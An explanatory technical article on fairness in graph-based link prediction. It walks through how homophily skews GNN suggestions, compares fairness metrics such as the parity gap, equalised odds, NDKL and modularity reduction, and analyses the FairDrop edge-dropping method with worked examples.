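# Making link prediction fairer by changing the adjacency matrix: edge dropping, edge reweighting and what they cost

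## How link predictors learn a group skew from existing connections

Link prediction means scoring pairs of nodes in a network by how likely they are to be, or become, connected. Social networks use it to suggest friends, and professional networks use it to suggest contacts. Researchers also test it on citation networks, where the nodes are papers. A link predictor relies mostly on existing connections. In social networks, people befriend others of their own gender, nationality or religion more often than chance would produce, a tendency sociologists call homophily. A predictor that learns from such a network tends to suggest more connections between people of the same group.

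Several methods try to reduce this skew by altering the connections the predictor learns from. Some delete connections inside a group, some change how much each connection counts, and some repair the network before learning begins. All of them usually make predictions somewhat less accurate. Following one prediction from start to finish shows why they could work.

### A network of eight people

In a small example network, two groups of four friends each have a different nationality. Ana, Ben, Cal and Dan form a ring: Ana knows Ben, Ben knows Cal, Cal knows Dan and Dan knows Ana. Eva, Fay, Gus and Hal form a second ring in the same way, and a friendship between Ana and Eva joins the two. Each person is a node and each friendship is an edge. Nationality is the sensitive attribute, the property that should not affect the predictions. Same-group edges join people of the same nationality, and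 cross-group edges join people of different nationalities (many papers write "intra" and "inter").

The adjacency matrix A represents the network as a table. The entry for two nodes is the weight of the edge between them, which is 1 here, or 0 if they have no edge.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dan | Eva | Fay | Gus | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
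| Cal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eva | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table doesn't list nationality, but anyone could guess the two groups from the positions of the ones. We can measure this pattern by comparing densities rather than counts. Of the 12 possible same-group friendships, 8 exist (67%), and of the 16 possible cross-group friendships, 1 exists (6%). Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, call the first density divided by the second the disparity ratio. The ratio here is 10.7, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean perfect balance.

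### From connections to scores

Most work on fair link prediction uses a graph neural network (GNN), a model that builds each node's vector by repeatedly averaging the vectors of its neighbours in the adjacency matrix A. In *FairDrop*, Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021) write the standard pipeline in two steps. First, the GNN takes A and a table X of node features, such as a user's profile or the words in a paper, and produces the node vectors Z = GNN(X, A). Then the score of a pair of nodes i and j is sigmoid(zᵢ · zⱼ). The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the pairs.

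In the version that Li and colleagues analyse, one round of averaging gives node v the new vector

(1 / deg(v)) × Σ aᵥᵤ u,

where the sum runs over v itself and its neighbours, u stands for each one's current vector, aᵥᵤ is the entry in the adjacency matrix, and deg(v) is the total of v's entries. The weight aᵥᵤ sets how much neighbour u contributes. Anyone who changes that entry changes the vectors and therefore the scores, and every method of editing edges depends on this.

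After averaging, a GNN layer multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights W. A typical model has two layers, so friends of friends also contribute to a node's output. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) leaves out the nonlinear steps and approximates L layers as Z ≈ ÃᴸXW, where Ã is the adjacency matrix after linking each node to itself and rescaling by the number of neighbours.

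Training adjusts W so that existing edges score high and unconnected pairs score low. Before training, researchers hide some edges (20% in Spinelli and colleagues' experiments), and afterwards they check whether the model ranks the hidden edges above pairs with no edge. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a real edge scores higher than a non-edge; 50% is chance. The hidden edges come from the same network, so they show the same homophily, and favouring same-group pairs raises a predictor's AUC.

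### What averaging does to the two groups

Suppose the only feature is how many hours a week each person runs. Ana, Ben, Cal and Dan run 4, 8, 2 and 6 hours; Eva, Fay, Gus and Hal run 3, 1, 5 and 3. The first group averages two hours more than the second, but the groups overlap (Cal runs less than Gus), and running hours would predict nationality poorly.

After one round of averaging, the first four values are 5.25, 4.67, 5.33 and 4.00, and the other four are 2.75, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.67. The two groups' values no longer overlap, so a model could separate the nationalities perfectly using a feature that hardly distinguished them before.

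The gap between the group averages shrank from 2.0 to 1.7. In a step of their proof, Li and colleagues show that averaging moves each group towards the other in proportion to its share of cross-group neighbours. This multiplies the gap by roughly 1 − (β₀ + β₁), where β₀ and β₁ are the average cross-group shares in the two groups. Only Ana and Eva have a friend in the other group, and that friend makes up a quarter of each one's average, so both shares are 1/16 and the factor is 0.875. The spread inside each group fell much more, from 6 hours to 1.3 in the first ring and from 4 to 0.9 in the second.

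Whether averaging strengthens the group signal depends on which of the two effects is larger. *FMP* (2022) multiplies the square of the fraction of the gap that survives by the factor by which the variance within the groups falls, and shows that the bias grows if the product exceeds 1. In the running example, the product is more than 12. The same analysis shows that strong enough homophily always satisfies this condition, and that denser networks concentrate the vectors further because each average includes more neighbours with the same attribute.

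The skew appears even without the running hours. Each person can instead start with a vector of eight entries that only identifies them, with a 1 in their own place and zeros elsewhere. After one round, Ben's vector has a third in the places of Ana, Ben and Cal, and Dan's has a third in the places of Ana, Cal and Dan. They overlap in two places, so their dot product is 2/9, or 0.22. Fay and Hal get the same score. Ana and Cal score 0.17, as do Eva and Gus. The best cross-group candidates, such as Ben and Eva, score 0.08, and 11 of the 15 unconnected cross-group pairs score zero. A system that suggested the top four pairs would suggest no cross-group friendships, even though nobody gave it nationalities or any trait that goes with them. Learned weights would change these numbers, but training on a network where eight of nine edges stay inside a group is unlikely to reverse the order.

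The high score for Ben and Dan is still reasonable, since they have two friends in common and may well get along. But the evidence that makes the prediction accurate also skews it, so every method of correction involves a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

It is also unclear how much of the skew is worth removing. In *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026) distinguish choice homophily, which comes from people's own characteristics and preferences, from induced homophily, which comes from the structure of the network and from algorithms that decide who meets whom. An adjacency matrix records edges from either kind as 1, and a predictor reproduces both kinds. When people accept its suggestions, the new edges feed into later predictions.

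Some same-group edges also contribute more to the skew than others. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* singles out those positioned to pass the group signal along repeatedly. Structural features other than homophily contribute too. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) generated networks with controlled properties and found that fairness results varied with these features even when homophily stayed constant.

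### Friends, contacts and job leads

The worry with friend suggestions is that segregation builds up slowly, but the stakes are more tangible for professional contacts, because suggested contacts demonstrably affect careers. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed randomised experiments on People You May Know, the LinkedIn feature that recommends new connections. Over five years, the experiments varied the share of weak ties in the networks of more than 20 million people, who formed 2 billion new ties and took 600,000 new jobs. The results supported the theory that weak ties help people change jobs, but the experiments did not vary the mix of groups among those ties.

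The evidence that skewed connections disadvantage whole groups is weaker than the literature on fair link prediction sometimes suggests. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, motivate their work with closed male networking circles that leave white women with 33% fewer job leads. The figure, which The Journalist's Resource also reports, comes from a 2009 paper by the sociologists Steve McDonald, Nan Lin and Dan Ao, who used a nationally representative US survey of 3,000 people. They did find this gap, but according to NC State's announcement, *Study Highlights Hurdles Facing Women, Minorities in Job Market*, white women had about as much social capital, meaning the extent and quality of their connections, as white men, and the researchers could not say why they heard of fewer openings. Differences in connections did explain part of the shortfall among Hispanics.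 Black men and women received as many leads as white men on average. The survey therefore supports a concern about skewed contact suggestions for some groups, but its best-known figure, the one for white women, describes a gap that differences in networks do not explain.

### The test networks

Researchers try their methods on a small set of public networks, and what counts as sensitive differs from one to the next.

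| Network | Nodes | Edges | Sensitive attribute | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 papers | 5,278 citations | topic (7) | 19.73 |
| PubMed | 19,717 papers | 44,327 citations | topic (3) | 5.33 |
| Citeseer | 3,312 papers | 4,660 citations | topic (6) | 3.74 |
| Oklahoma97 | 3,111 university users | 73,230 friendships | gender | 1.73 |
| NBA | 403 basketball players | 7,434 Twitter links | nationality (US or not) | about 1.7 |
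| UNC28 | 4,018 university users | 65,287 friendships | gender | 1.19 |
| Facebook#1684 | 786 users | 14,024 friendships | gender | 1.11 |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | 361,932 friendships | gender | about 0.84 |
| Pokec-z | 67,796 users | 432,569 friendships | gender | about 0.82 |
| DBLP | 3,980 authors | 6,965 co-authorships | continent (5) | no figure |

The exact ratios come from Li and colleagues, and the DBLP row comes from Spinelli and colleagues. The approximate ratios follow from the homophily figures in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026), which compares the share of same-group edges in each network with the share expected under random mixing.

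In the citation networks, a paper's topic stands in for a demographic group. No one loses an opportunity when a paper cites another on the same topic, and readers looking for related work usually want papers on the same topic. Researchers use these networks because they are public and their skew is large. The citation networks have the three largest ratios in the table, while the gender networks range from moderately skewed to nearly balanced.

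In Cora, 81% of the edges join papers on the same topic, compared with about 18% of the unconnected pairs. A predictor that used only whether two papers share a topic would therefore reach an AUC of about 82%. On UNC28, a predictor that used only whether two users share a gender would reach about 52%, barely above chance. Yet the ordinary GNN that Li and colleagues trained on UNC28 scored 87.6%, so nearly all of its accuracy must come from something other than gender. Removing the attribute's influence should therefore reduce accuracy far less on UNC28 than on Cora, and a result on one dataset is weak evidence about the other.

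In Pokec, a Slovak social network, friendships link people of different genders slightly more often than chance, so there is no same-gender skew to remove. Yet Mattos and colleagues list only 5% of its edges as cross-group. When Oldenburg and colleagues tried to reproduce the work, they found that the sensitive attribute switched between gender and region across its text, tables and code. They settled on gender and counted 54% cross-group edges in Pokec-n, but for Pokec-z their tables list 5% in one place and 55% in another.

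Datasets with the same name can also differ. "Facebook" refers to samples of 786, 1,045 or 4,039 users depending on the paper, and Spinelli and colleagues use a version of Cora with about 50% more edges.

### Where a correction can enter

*FairSIN* (2024) traces the leak of the sensitive attribute into the node vectors to two quantities: how much more likely a node is to have same-group than cross-group neighbours, and how much the groups' features differ. Shrinking either one reduces the leak. Editing the adjacency matrix changes the first. A method can edit the graph once before training, and any model can then use the result. It can also keep changing the graph during training, as FairDrop does by drawing a new random copy with fewer same-group edges for every pass over the data. Instead of editing edges, a designer can change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, by adding a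 penalty for the parity gap. This gap is the difference in average score between same-group and cross-group pairs. Finally, the system can reorder the ranking after scoring, before anyone receives a suggestion.

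## Choosing how to measure fairness between groups of links

Before editing a network, a designer needs a way to measure fairness. The parity gap is the usual choice, but different measures can disagree. When Spinelli and colleagues tested one method of reweighting edges on the citation network Cora, it cut the gap between same-group and cross-group pairs from 53.5 to 32.3 percentage points. However, the gap in how much each group takes part in the predicted links grew from 13.6 to 23.0 points.

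### The parity gap

Li and colleagues call their criterion dyadic fairness, after "dyad", a word for a pair. It requires that a pair's predicted score not depend on whether its two nodes share the sensitive attribute. If g(u, v) is the score of nodes u and v, and S(u) is the group of u, then

Pr(g(u, v) | S(u) = S(v)) = Pr(g(u, v) | S(u) ≠ S(v)).

The criterion adapts demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give two groups of people positive outcomes, such as loan approvals, at the same rate. In link prediction, the two groups contain pairs of nodes instead of people.

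Read literally, the definition requires both kinds of pair to have the same distribution of scores. The parity gap compares only their averages:

ΔDP = | E[g(u, v) | S(u) = S(v)] − E[g(u, v) | S(u) ≠ S(v)] |,

where E stands for the average. Suppose five same-group pairs score 0.9 and five score 0.3, while ten cross-group pairs all score 0.6. Both averages are 0.6, so ΔDP is 0, yet a site that shows the five best suggestions shows only same-group pairs.

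The gap also depends on the scale of the scores. In the network of eight people from the previous section, the average dot product is 0.19 for the four unconnected same-group pairs and 0.02 for the 15 unconnected cross-group pairs, a gap of 0.17. The sigmoid function maps these scores to values between 0.50 and 0.56, which reduces the gap to 0.04 without changing the ranking. A small ΔDP may therefore only mean that all the scores are close together.

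### Three ways to group the pairs

Splitting pairs only into same-group and cross-group can also hide large differences between same-group pairs. Suppose a network has two groups, A and B, and a predictor gives 40 A–A pairs an average score of 0.8, 20 B–B pairs an average of 0.2, and 40 A–B pairs an average of 0.6. The same-group average is (40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 60 = 0.6, which equals the cross-group average. The parity gap is therefore 0, even though the system would rarely suggest one member of B to another.

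Masrour, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, distinguished this split, which they call mixed dyadic-level protection, from subgroup dyadic-level protection, which treats every combination of groups as its own type of pair. Spinelli and colleagues added a grouping by participation. Each pair counts twice, once for the group at each end, so an A–A pair counts twice for A, and an A–B pair counts once for A and once for B. Whatever the grouping, the gap is the highest average minus the lowest:

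ΔDP = max E[g | D = d] − min E[g | D = d],

where D is the type of pair and the maximum and minimum run over all types d.

| Grouping | Average scores in the example | Gap | Types of pair with m groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-group against cross-group | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Participation of each group | A 0.73, B 0.40 | 0.33 | m |
| Every combination of groups | A–A 0.80, A–B 0.60, B–B 0.20 | 0.60 | m(m + 1)/2 |

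The subgroup gap, in the last row, is the strictest. The averages in the other two rows are weighted averages of the subgroup averages, so they cannot lie further apart than the subgroup averages do. If the subgroup gap is zero, the other two gaps must be zero too. A zero in one of the two coarser gaps does not guarantee a zero in the other, which is why they could move in opposite directions on Cora. For example, if A and B were the same size, A–A and B–B pairs scored 0.9 and A–B pairs scored 0.1, both groups would participate equally, but the suggestions would be almost completely segregated.

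Mattos and colleagues illustrate the problem with two lists of ten suggestions for the same small network. Both lists have the same parity gap (ΔDP) because they contain the same number of same-group pairs, but one list gives far more of those pairs to one group. They warn that a group could stay underrepresented over many rounds of suggestions without this showing up in ΔDP.

The drawback of the subgroup gap is that the number of pair types grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. Two groups produce 3 types, while Cora's seven topics produce 28. Some types then have few examples, and the gap depends only on the highest and lowest averages. An ordinary GNN on Cora had a subgroup gap of 88.3 points, and Spinelli and colleagues found the subgroup measures especially hard to improve. They attribute this to Cora's many topics and its large imbalance between same-topic and cross-topic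 links. Small samples probably also contribute, so reports of a subgroup gap should include the number of pairs behind each average.

Even this grouping misses some disparities. If suggestions have a direction, recommending women to men differs from recommending men to women. *FairSNA* (2022), a survey of fairness in social network analysis, therefore separates four types of recommendation for two genders and measures bias as the variance of their probabilities. *Networked Inequality* (Subramonian, Sagun and Sun, 2023) uses a second attribute to measure gaps inside a group, for instance between men and women within computer science. Such gaps appear when a GNN's scores rise with a node's number of connections and one part of the group has more connections than the other.

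### Equal error rates and equal meaning

Parity doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. Subramonian (2022), in a blog post with the same title as Li and colleagues' paper, describes a predictor that suggests same-group and cross-group links at the same rate, but picks the same-group links accurately and the cross-group links at random. Suppose there are 100 candidate pairs of each type, and 30 of the same-group pairs and 10 of the cross-group pairs are real links. The predictor suggests the 30 real same-group links and 30 random cross-group pairs, about 3 of which are real. The parity gap is 0 because it suggests 30% of each type, but it finds every real same-group link and only about 30% of the real cross-group links.

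The equalised-odds gap, ΔEO, detects this difference. It uses the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real edges that the predictor suggests, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-edges that it suggests. With Y = 1 for a real edge and Ŷ = 1 for a suggested one,

ΔTPR = max P(Ŷ = 1 | D = d, Y = 1) − min P(Ŷ = 1 | D = d, Y = 1),

ΔFPR = max P(Ŷ = 1 | D = d, Y = 0) − min P(Ŷ = 1 | D = d, Y = 0),

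ΔEO = max(ΔTPR, ΔFPR).

In the example, ΔTPR is 0.7. ΔFPR is 0.3, because the predictor suggests 27 of the 90 cross-group non-edges and none of the same-group ones. ΔEO is therefore 0.7.

These formulas come from Spinelli and colleagues, and other papers define ΔEO differently. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, define it as the difference in average score on real edges only, which ignores false suggestions. Li and colleagues report four separate figures: the gaps in average score on real edges and on non-edges, and the largest differences in false negative and true negative rates at any threshold. The measures diverged in their results for the university network UNC28, where the ordinary GNN had a parity gap of 2.2 points, but its false negative rate (the share of real edges it missed) differed by up to 7.6 points between same-group and cross-group pairs.

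Fairness researchers call equal scores "independence" and equal error rates "separation". A third criterion, "sufficiency", requires that pairs with the same score, say 0.7, be equally likely to turn out to be linked whether they are same-group or cross-group. In the example above, same-group suggestions are always right and cross-group suggestions are right one time in ten. Subramonian notes that Li and colleagues did not test sufficiency, and that the three criteria are mutually exclusive except in degenerate cases.

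A perfect predictor shows why parity conflicts with the other two measures. In the network of eight people, it would give every friendship a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. It would make no errors for same-group or cross-group pairs, and its scores would mean the same thing for both. But its parity gap would be 0.60, the difference in friendship density between the two types of pair.

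How large this conflict looks depends on which pairs researchers test. In Cora, same-topic pairs are far more common among edges than among unconnected pairs (non-edges). If a test set contained one random non-edge for every edge, a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of about 0.63. Over all possible pairs, very few of which are edges, its gap would be less than 0.01. Oldenburg and colleagues chose non-edges with the same mix of pair types as the edges, and a perfect predictor would have no gap on such a test set. Parity gaps from different papers are comparable only if the papers sampled non-edges in the same way.

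### Position in the ranking

Most systems show a ranked list, and people pay most attention to the top. Mattos and colleagues describe three lists of ten suggestions for a network in which 50% of the edges are A–A, 20% are A–B and 30% are B–B. One list contains too many A–A pairs. Another has the right mix but puts the same-group pairs at the top, and the last has the right mix, spread evenly. All three could have the same ΔDP, because averages and counts do not depend on order.

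They propose to use NDKL instead, a measure from earlier work on LinkedIn's talent search. It compares the mix of pair types with a target mix at every position in the ranking:

NDKL = (1/Z) × Σₖ [1 / log₂(k + 1)] × D(π̂ₖ ‖ π).

Here π is the target mix, π̂ₖ is the mix among the top k pairs, and Z is the sum of the weights 1 / log₂(k + 1). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two mixes match and grows as they differ. The weight is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.29 for the tenth, so deviations near the top count most.

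An example target is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) for A–A, A–B and B–B pairs. After one suggestion, the mix contains only one type, so D is ln(1/πᵢ) for that type i. The first term of the sum is therefore ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 for an A–A pair, ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 for a B–B pair and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 for an A–B pair. If an A–A pair comes first and a B–B pair second, the mix becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5). Its divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.26, and with a weight of 0.63 the second term is 0.16.

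Continuing to the tenth position shows the effect of order. Both lists below match the target mix exactly once all ten pairs are in.

| Order of the ten suggestions | NDKL |
|---|---|
| A–A, A–A, A–A, A–A, A–A, B–B, B–B, B–B, A–B, A–B | 0.51 |
| A–A, B–B, A–B, A–A, B–B, A–A, A–A, A–B, B–B, A–A | 0.20 |

About three quarters of the 0.20 comes from the first position, where a single pair cannot match a mix. NDKL therefore approaches zero only in long lists, and its values can't be compared between lists of different lengths. On one Facebook network, the re-ranking method of Mattos and colleagues had an NDKL of 0.22 over the first 100 pairs and 0.04 over the first 1,000. Oldenburg and colleagues also use attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which avoids this fixed penalty. It adds up the position weights that each type of pair receives over the whole list, converts the totals to shares,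 and sums their absolute differences from the target shares. The two lists in the table have AWRF values of 0.30 and 0.06.

In Mattos and colleagues' experiments on a credit network, the GraphAIR method had a ΔDP of 0.00 and an NDKL of 0.67. These exact figures may be unreliable, because Oldenburg and colleagues found that the released code calculated the target mix from the groups of single nodes instead of pairs, and calculated ΔDP from the group at only one end of each edge. With corrected code, ΔDP still hardly changed with the balance between the two kinds of same-group pair, while NDKL varied widely. The arithmetic in the table leads to the same conclusion about order without any experiment.

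### Preserving the network's mix or changing it

Mattos and colleagues use the network's existing mix as the target. A low NDKL then means that the predictor does not amplify segregation, though it may preserve past segregation. In the network of eight people, 4/9 of the friendships are within each nationality and the remaining 1/9 are cross-group. The top four suggestions are two pairs within each nationality and no cross-group pairs, yet their mix diverges from the target by only 0.12. A list with two cross-group pairs and one pair within each nationality would diverge by 0.46 and so count as less fair. Oldenburg and colleagues accordingly describe the existing mix as a target for avoiding amplification, not for correcting bias.

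The same formula works with other targets. If the target is each type's share of the candidate pairs, NDKL becomes a rank-aware version of parity. In the example, 15 of the 19 unconnected pairs are cross-group, so about three of the four suggestions would have to be cross-group to meet this target.

Masrour and colleagues measure the change in segregation directly. They start from modularity, Q, which is the share of edges that are same-group minus the share expected if the same nodes, with the same numbers of connections, were linked at random. Among first-year pupils at a Dutch secondary school, the modularity of friendships by gender was 0.30 in 2003 and 0.02 in 2004. Their fairness measure is

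modred = (Q_ref − Q_pred) / Q_ref,

where Q_ref belongs to a reference network and Q_pred to the network after adding the predicted links. A positive value means that the predictions make the network less segregated than the reference.

The network of eight people has a modularity of 0.39. Adding the top four suggestions would raise it to 0.42, so modred would be −0.09 with the present network as the reference. Adding the list with two cross-group pairs would lower it to 0.27, for a modred of 0.31. The top four suggestions score better on NDKL with the existing mix as its target, but the list with two cross-group pairs scores better on modred.

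A network-wide measure can also improve without helping the network's most segregated members. Marey and colleagues argue that a model trained to reduce ΔDP while staying accurate will mostly predict the most likely cross-group links, which are where the groups already mix. In the example, four unconnected cross-group pairs have a friend in common, and all four include Ana or Eva, who each already have a friend of the other nationality. Raising the dot products of these pairs from 0.08 to 0.73 would close the gap in average dot products but would not help Cal or Gus.

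Their alternative, k-hop fairness, considers only pairs at a fixed distance k, meaning that the shortest path between the two nodes has k steps. For each node v, the exposure to group s is the average of h(v, v′) over all nodes v′ exactly k steps away, where h is the predicted score and nodes outside s count as zero. Averaging over the members of a group, with equal weight for each, gives φ(s₁→s), the exposure of group s₁ to group s. The k-hop gap is then

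NF⁽ᵏ⁾ = max | φ(s₁→s) − φ(s₂→s) |,

where the maximum runs over every group s and every two different groups s₁ and s₂. At k = 3, the candidates in the example include Cal with Eva and Gus with Ana, so an improvement at that distance could reach people whom the easiest cross-group links leave out.

All these measures describe the network at one moment, but accepted suggestions add new edges to it. Perez and colleagues point out that a predictor can satisfy parity at first and still amplify bias as the network evolves. An operator would therefore need to repeat the measurement as the network grows.

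### When parity is the wrong aim

Li and colleagues justify parity by its long-term effects. If a site mainly recommends users of the same religion or ethnic group to each other, the new links accumulate and people's social lives become more segregated. They make a similar argument about news apps, where matching articles to readers' politics narrows what they see. Equal scores for same-group and cross-group pairs would lead to more contact between groups.

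Subramonian objects to parity because many marginalised people, including LGBTQIA+, Black, Latine and Indigenous people, rely on safe spaces online. Recommending hostile users or news sources to them can cause severe psychological harm and violate their privacy. Many also feel isolated offline and want to find others who share their identity, which parity makes harder.

This objection is stronger when one group is much smaller than the other. If a group makes up 5% of a site's users and every pair is equally likely to be suggested, about one in 20 suggestions to its members will come from their own group. For the majority, the figure is 19 in 20. Parity would therefore remove most of the same-group suggestions that a minority might receive in a segregated network, while the majority would see little change.

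But Subramonian also gives an example that supports parity. David responds to an advert for a software engineering job, and the site then shows the advert to people it predicts are connected to him. If it predicts a link between David and Adam but not between David and Sophia, only Adam sees the job. Parity is therefore easier to defend for links that carry job openings or professional information than for links that provide friendship or support. Neither Li and colleagues nor Subramonian tested how users respond to more mixed suggestions, so it is unknown how large the benefit and the harm would be.

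### Matching the measure to the use

The plain parity gap is useful for comparing methods under the same test conditions because it is easy to calculate and most published results include it. For a system that people will use, the choice of measure depends on the effects of its predictions.

| Use | Suitable measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading adverts or information along predicted links | Subgroup gap | Each person's group, and enough pairs of every type |
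| Finding real contacts equally well for every type of pair | ΔEO, by subgroup | The same, plus which links are real |
| Showing scores to users as probabilities | Sufficiency | The same, with enough pairs at each score level |
| Ranking suggestions without adding to segregation | NDKL with the existing mix as target | Each person's group, and the mix of edges in the whole network |
| Ranking suggestions to reduce segregation | NDKL with a more mixed target, together with modred | Each person's group, the network's edges and an agreed target |
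| Reaching people in segregated parts of a network | k-hop gap | Each person's group, and distances between nodes |

Measuring the gap between same-group and cross-group pairs requires the least information, since it only requires knowing whether two people share the attribute, not which group either belongs to. This offers little privacy, however, because with enough of these pairs, one can work out which people are in the same group. Measures based on error rates count a suggested link as an error if the edge is missing, but in a social network, a missing edge may mean that two people would not get along or only that they have never met. If past segregation kept them apart, counting the suggestion as an error builds that segregation into the measure. Records of which suggestions people accepted would be better evidence, though only for pairs that the system has already suggested.

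All the measures in the table also depend on the quality of the group labels. Subramonian writes that they assume the sensitive attribute is known, measurable, discrete and static. Privacy laws often prevent a site from knowing it, and disclosing a disability or sexual orientation can be dangerous. If only some users disclose their group, the gaps and target mixes describe those users and may not hold for the rest. Gender and ethnicity do not always fit fixed categories, and a person's identity can change after the site records it. A numeric attribute such as age is easier to handle because the assortativity coefficient, a version of modularity given by Masrour and colleagues, uses the numbers directly instead of age groups.

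## Randomly dropping same-group edges during training

The simplest way to edit the adjacency matrix is to delete some of the same-group edges at random. FairDrop, by Spinelli and colleagues, repeats this random deletion for every epoch (pass over the data), so the model learns from many thinned versions of the network. The method is fast, taking two seconds to train a GNN on Cora. It is also still current, as one of only four methods that *FairProp* (2026) lists for fair link prediction.

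### One epoch, step by step

1. Mark every cross-group edge 1 and every same-group edge 0.
2. Flip each mark with probability ½ − δ, where δ is a number between 0 and ½ that the designer chooses.
3. Keep the edges whose mark is now 1 and delete the others.

A cross-group edge starts with a 1 and survives if its mark stays the same, which has probability ½ + δ. A same-group edge starts with a 0 and survives only if its mark flips, which has probability ½ − δ. In matrix form,

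A_fair = A ∘ rr(M),

where M is the table of marks, rr is the random flipping and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Pairs without an edge have a 0 in A, so they still have a 0 afterwards, and FairDrop never adds an edge. In an undirected network, a program should flip once per friendship. If it flipped the two entries for Ana–Ben and Ben–Ana separately, the friendship could survive in one direction only.

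The flipping comes from randomised response, a 1965 survey technique for sensitive questions. The respondent tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or let a second toss choose the answer. With fair coins, three answers in four are true, which corresponds to δ = 0.25. The noise protects respondents' privacy in a survey, but it protects nobody's in FairDrop, which computes the marks from everyone's true group.

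With δ = 0.25, a copy of the eight-person network keeps on average two of its eight same-nationality friendships, while Ana and Eva stay friends in three copies out of four. Ben loses both his friends in 56% of the copies, and his average then contains only himself.

At δ = 0.5, only the friendship between Ana and Eva remains. One round of averaging moves both of them to 3.5 running hours a week and leaves the other six people's hours unchanged. The gap between the group averages is then 1.75 hours, slightly more than the 1.71 hours that averaging over all nine friendships produces. But the spread inside the groups stays at 6 and 4 hours instead of shrinking to 1.3 and 0.9, so the groups still overlap and nationality is still hard to predict from running hours. In this network, deleting same-group edges helps by keeping the members of each group different from one another, and hardly moves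 the groups closer together. It also leaves six people with no neighbours. If each person starts with a vector that only identifies them, the score of Ben and Dan falls from 0.22 to zero, although they have two friends in common.

Because the copies change, a model trained with a smaller δ still learns from every edge eventually. Spinelli and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, so with δ = 0.25 each same-group edge appears in about 50 copies and each cross-group edge in about 150. They conjecture that this variety helps, as it does in ordinary dropout, where random deletions stop a model from relying too heavily on any one input. Ordinary dropout is turned off after training. If edge dropping is too, and the finished model averages over the full network, any gain in fairness has to come from the weights it learned on the thinned copies.

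### What δ does to Cora

The standard version of Cora has 4,275 same-topic and 1,003 cross-topic edges. An average copy contains the following numbers.

| δ | Same-topic edges | Cross-topic edges | Cross-topic share | Edges dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4,275 | 1,003 | 19% | 0% |
| 0 | 2,138 | 502 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.16 | 1,454 | 662 | 31% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 1,069 | 752 | 41% | 65% |
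| 0.31 | 812 | 812 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,003 | 100% | 81% |

At δ = 0, FairDrop is ordinary edge dropout at a rate of 50%, and the mix of edges doesn't change. At δ = 0.5, it deletes every same-topic edge and keeps every cross-topic one, so every epoch uses the same network.

The same δ produces different mixes of cross-group and same-group edges in different networks, because it multiplies the original ratio of cross-group to same-group edges by a fixed factor, (½ + δ)/(½ − δ). The factor is 3 at δ = 0.25 and 9 at δ = 0.4. *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021) uses a sample of the social network Pokec-z with 28,336 same-group edges and 1,140 cross-group ones. With δ = 0.25, about 7,084 and 855 would remain, raising the cross-group share from 4% to 11%. To get equal numbers of both kinds, δ has to equal the original share of same-group edges minus ½, which is 0.31 for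 Cora and 0.46 for this sample.

The table also shows a difficulty in testing the method. Spinelli and colleagues compare FairDrop at δ = 0.25 with ordinary dropout at 50%, but FairDrop removes more edges than that wherever same-group edges are in the majority. If p is the share of same-group edges, it drops a fraction

½ + δ(2p − 1)

of the network, or 65% of Cora. Any difference in the results could come from which edges disappeared or from how many. A proper control would delete 65% of the edges without regard to topic.

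The FairDrop results suggest that randomly dropping edges does not by itself explain the gain in fairness. On the larger version of Cora, random edge dropping widened a GNN's parity gap from 53.5 to 56.4 points, while FairDrop narrowed it to 52.9. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) also found that random edge dropping worsened both accuracy and parity on Pokec-n, though the task was to classify users, not to predict links. Neither comparison ensured that the methods deleted the same number of edges, and the 3.5-point difference between random dropping and FairDrop on Cora is small enough for that to matter.

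### Choosing δ

Spinelli and colleagues kept δ at 0.25 in their main experiments and varied it in two others. On the citation network Citeseer, a GNN trained with δ between about 0.2 and 0.3 had an equal or better AUC and a smaller parity gap. Above that range, the AUC fell sharply. They suggest that a strong bias changes the network drastically and removes the randomness that makes dropout useful. They also suggest that this effect is worse with small datasets and with a model that only uses information from nodes within two steps.

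On the Facebook data, they varied δ for vectors that came from random walks, using 100 runs on a single split. As δ increased, the AUC rose and gender became harder to recover from the vectors. Their explanation is that cross-group edges help a model predict links, although they hinder node classification by blurring the groups together.

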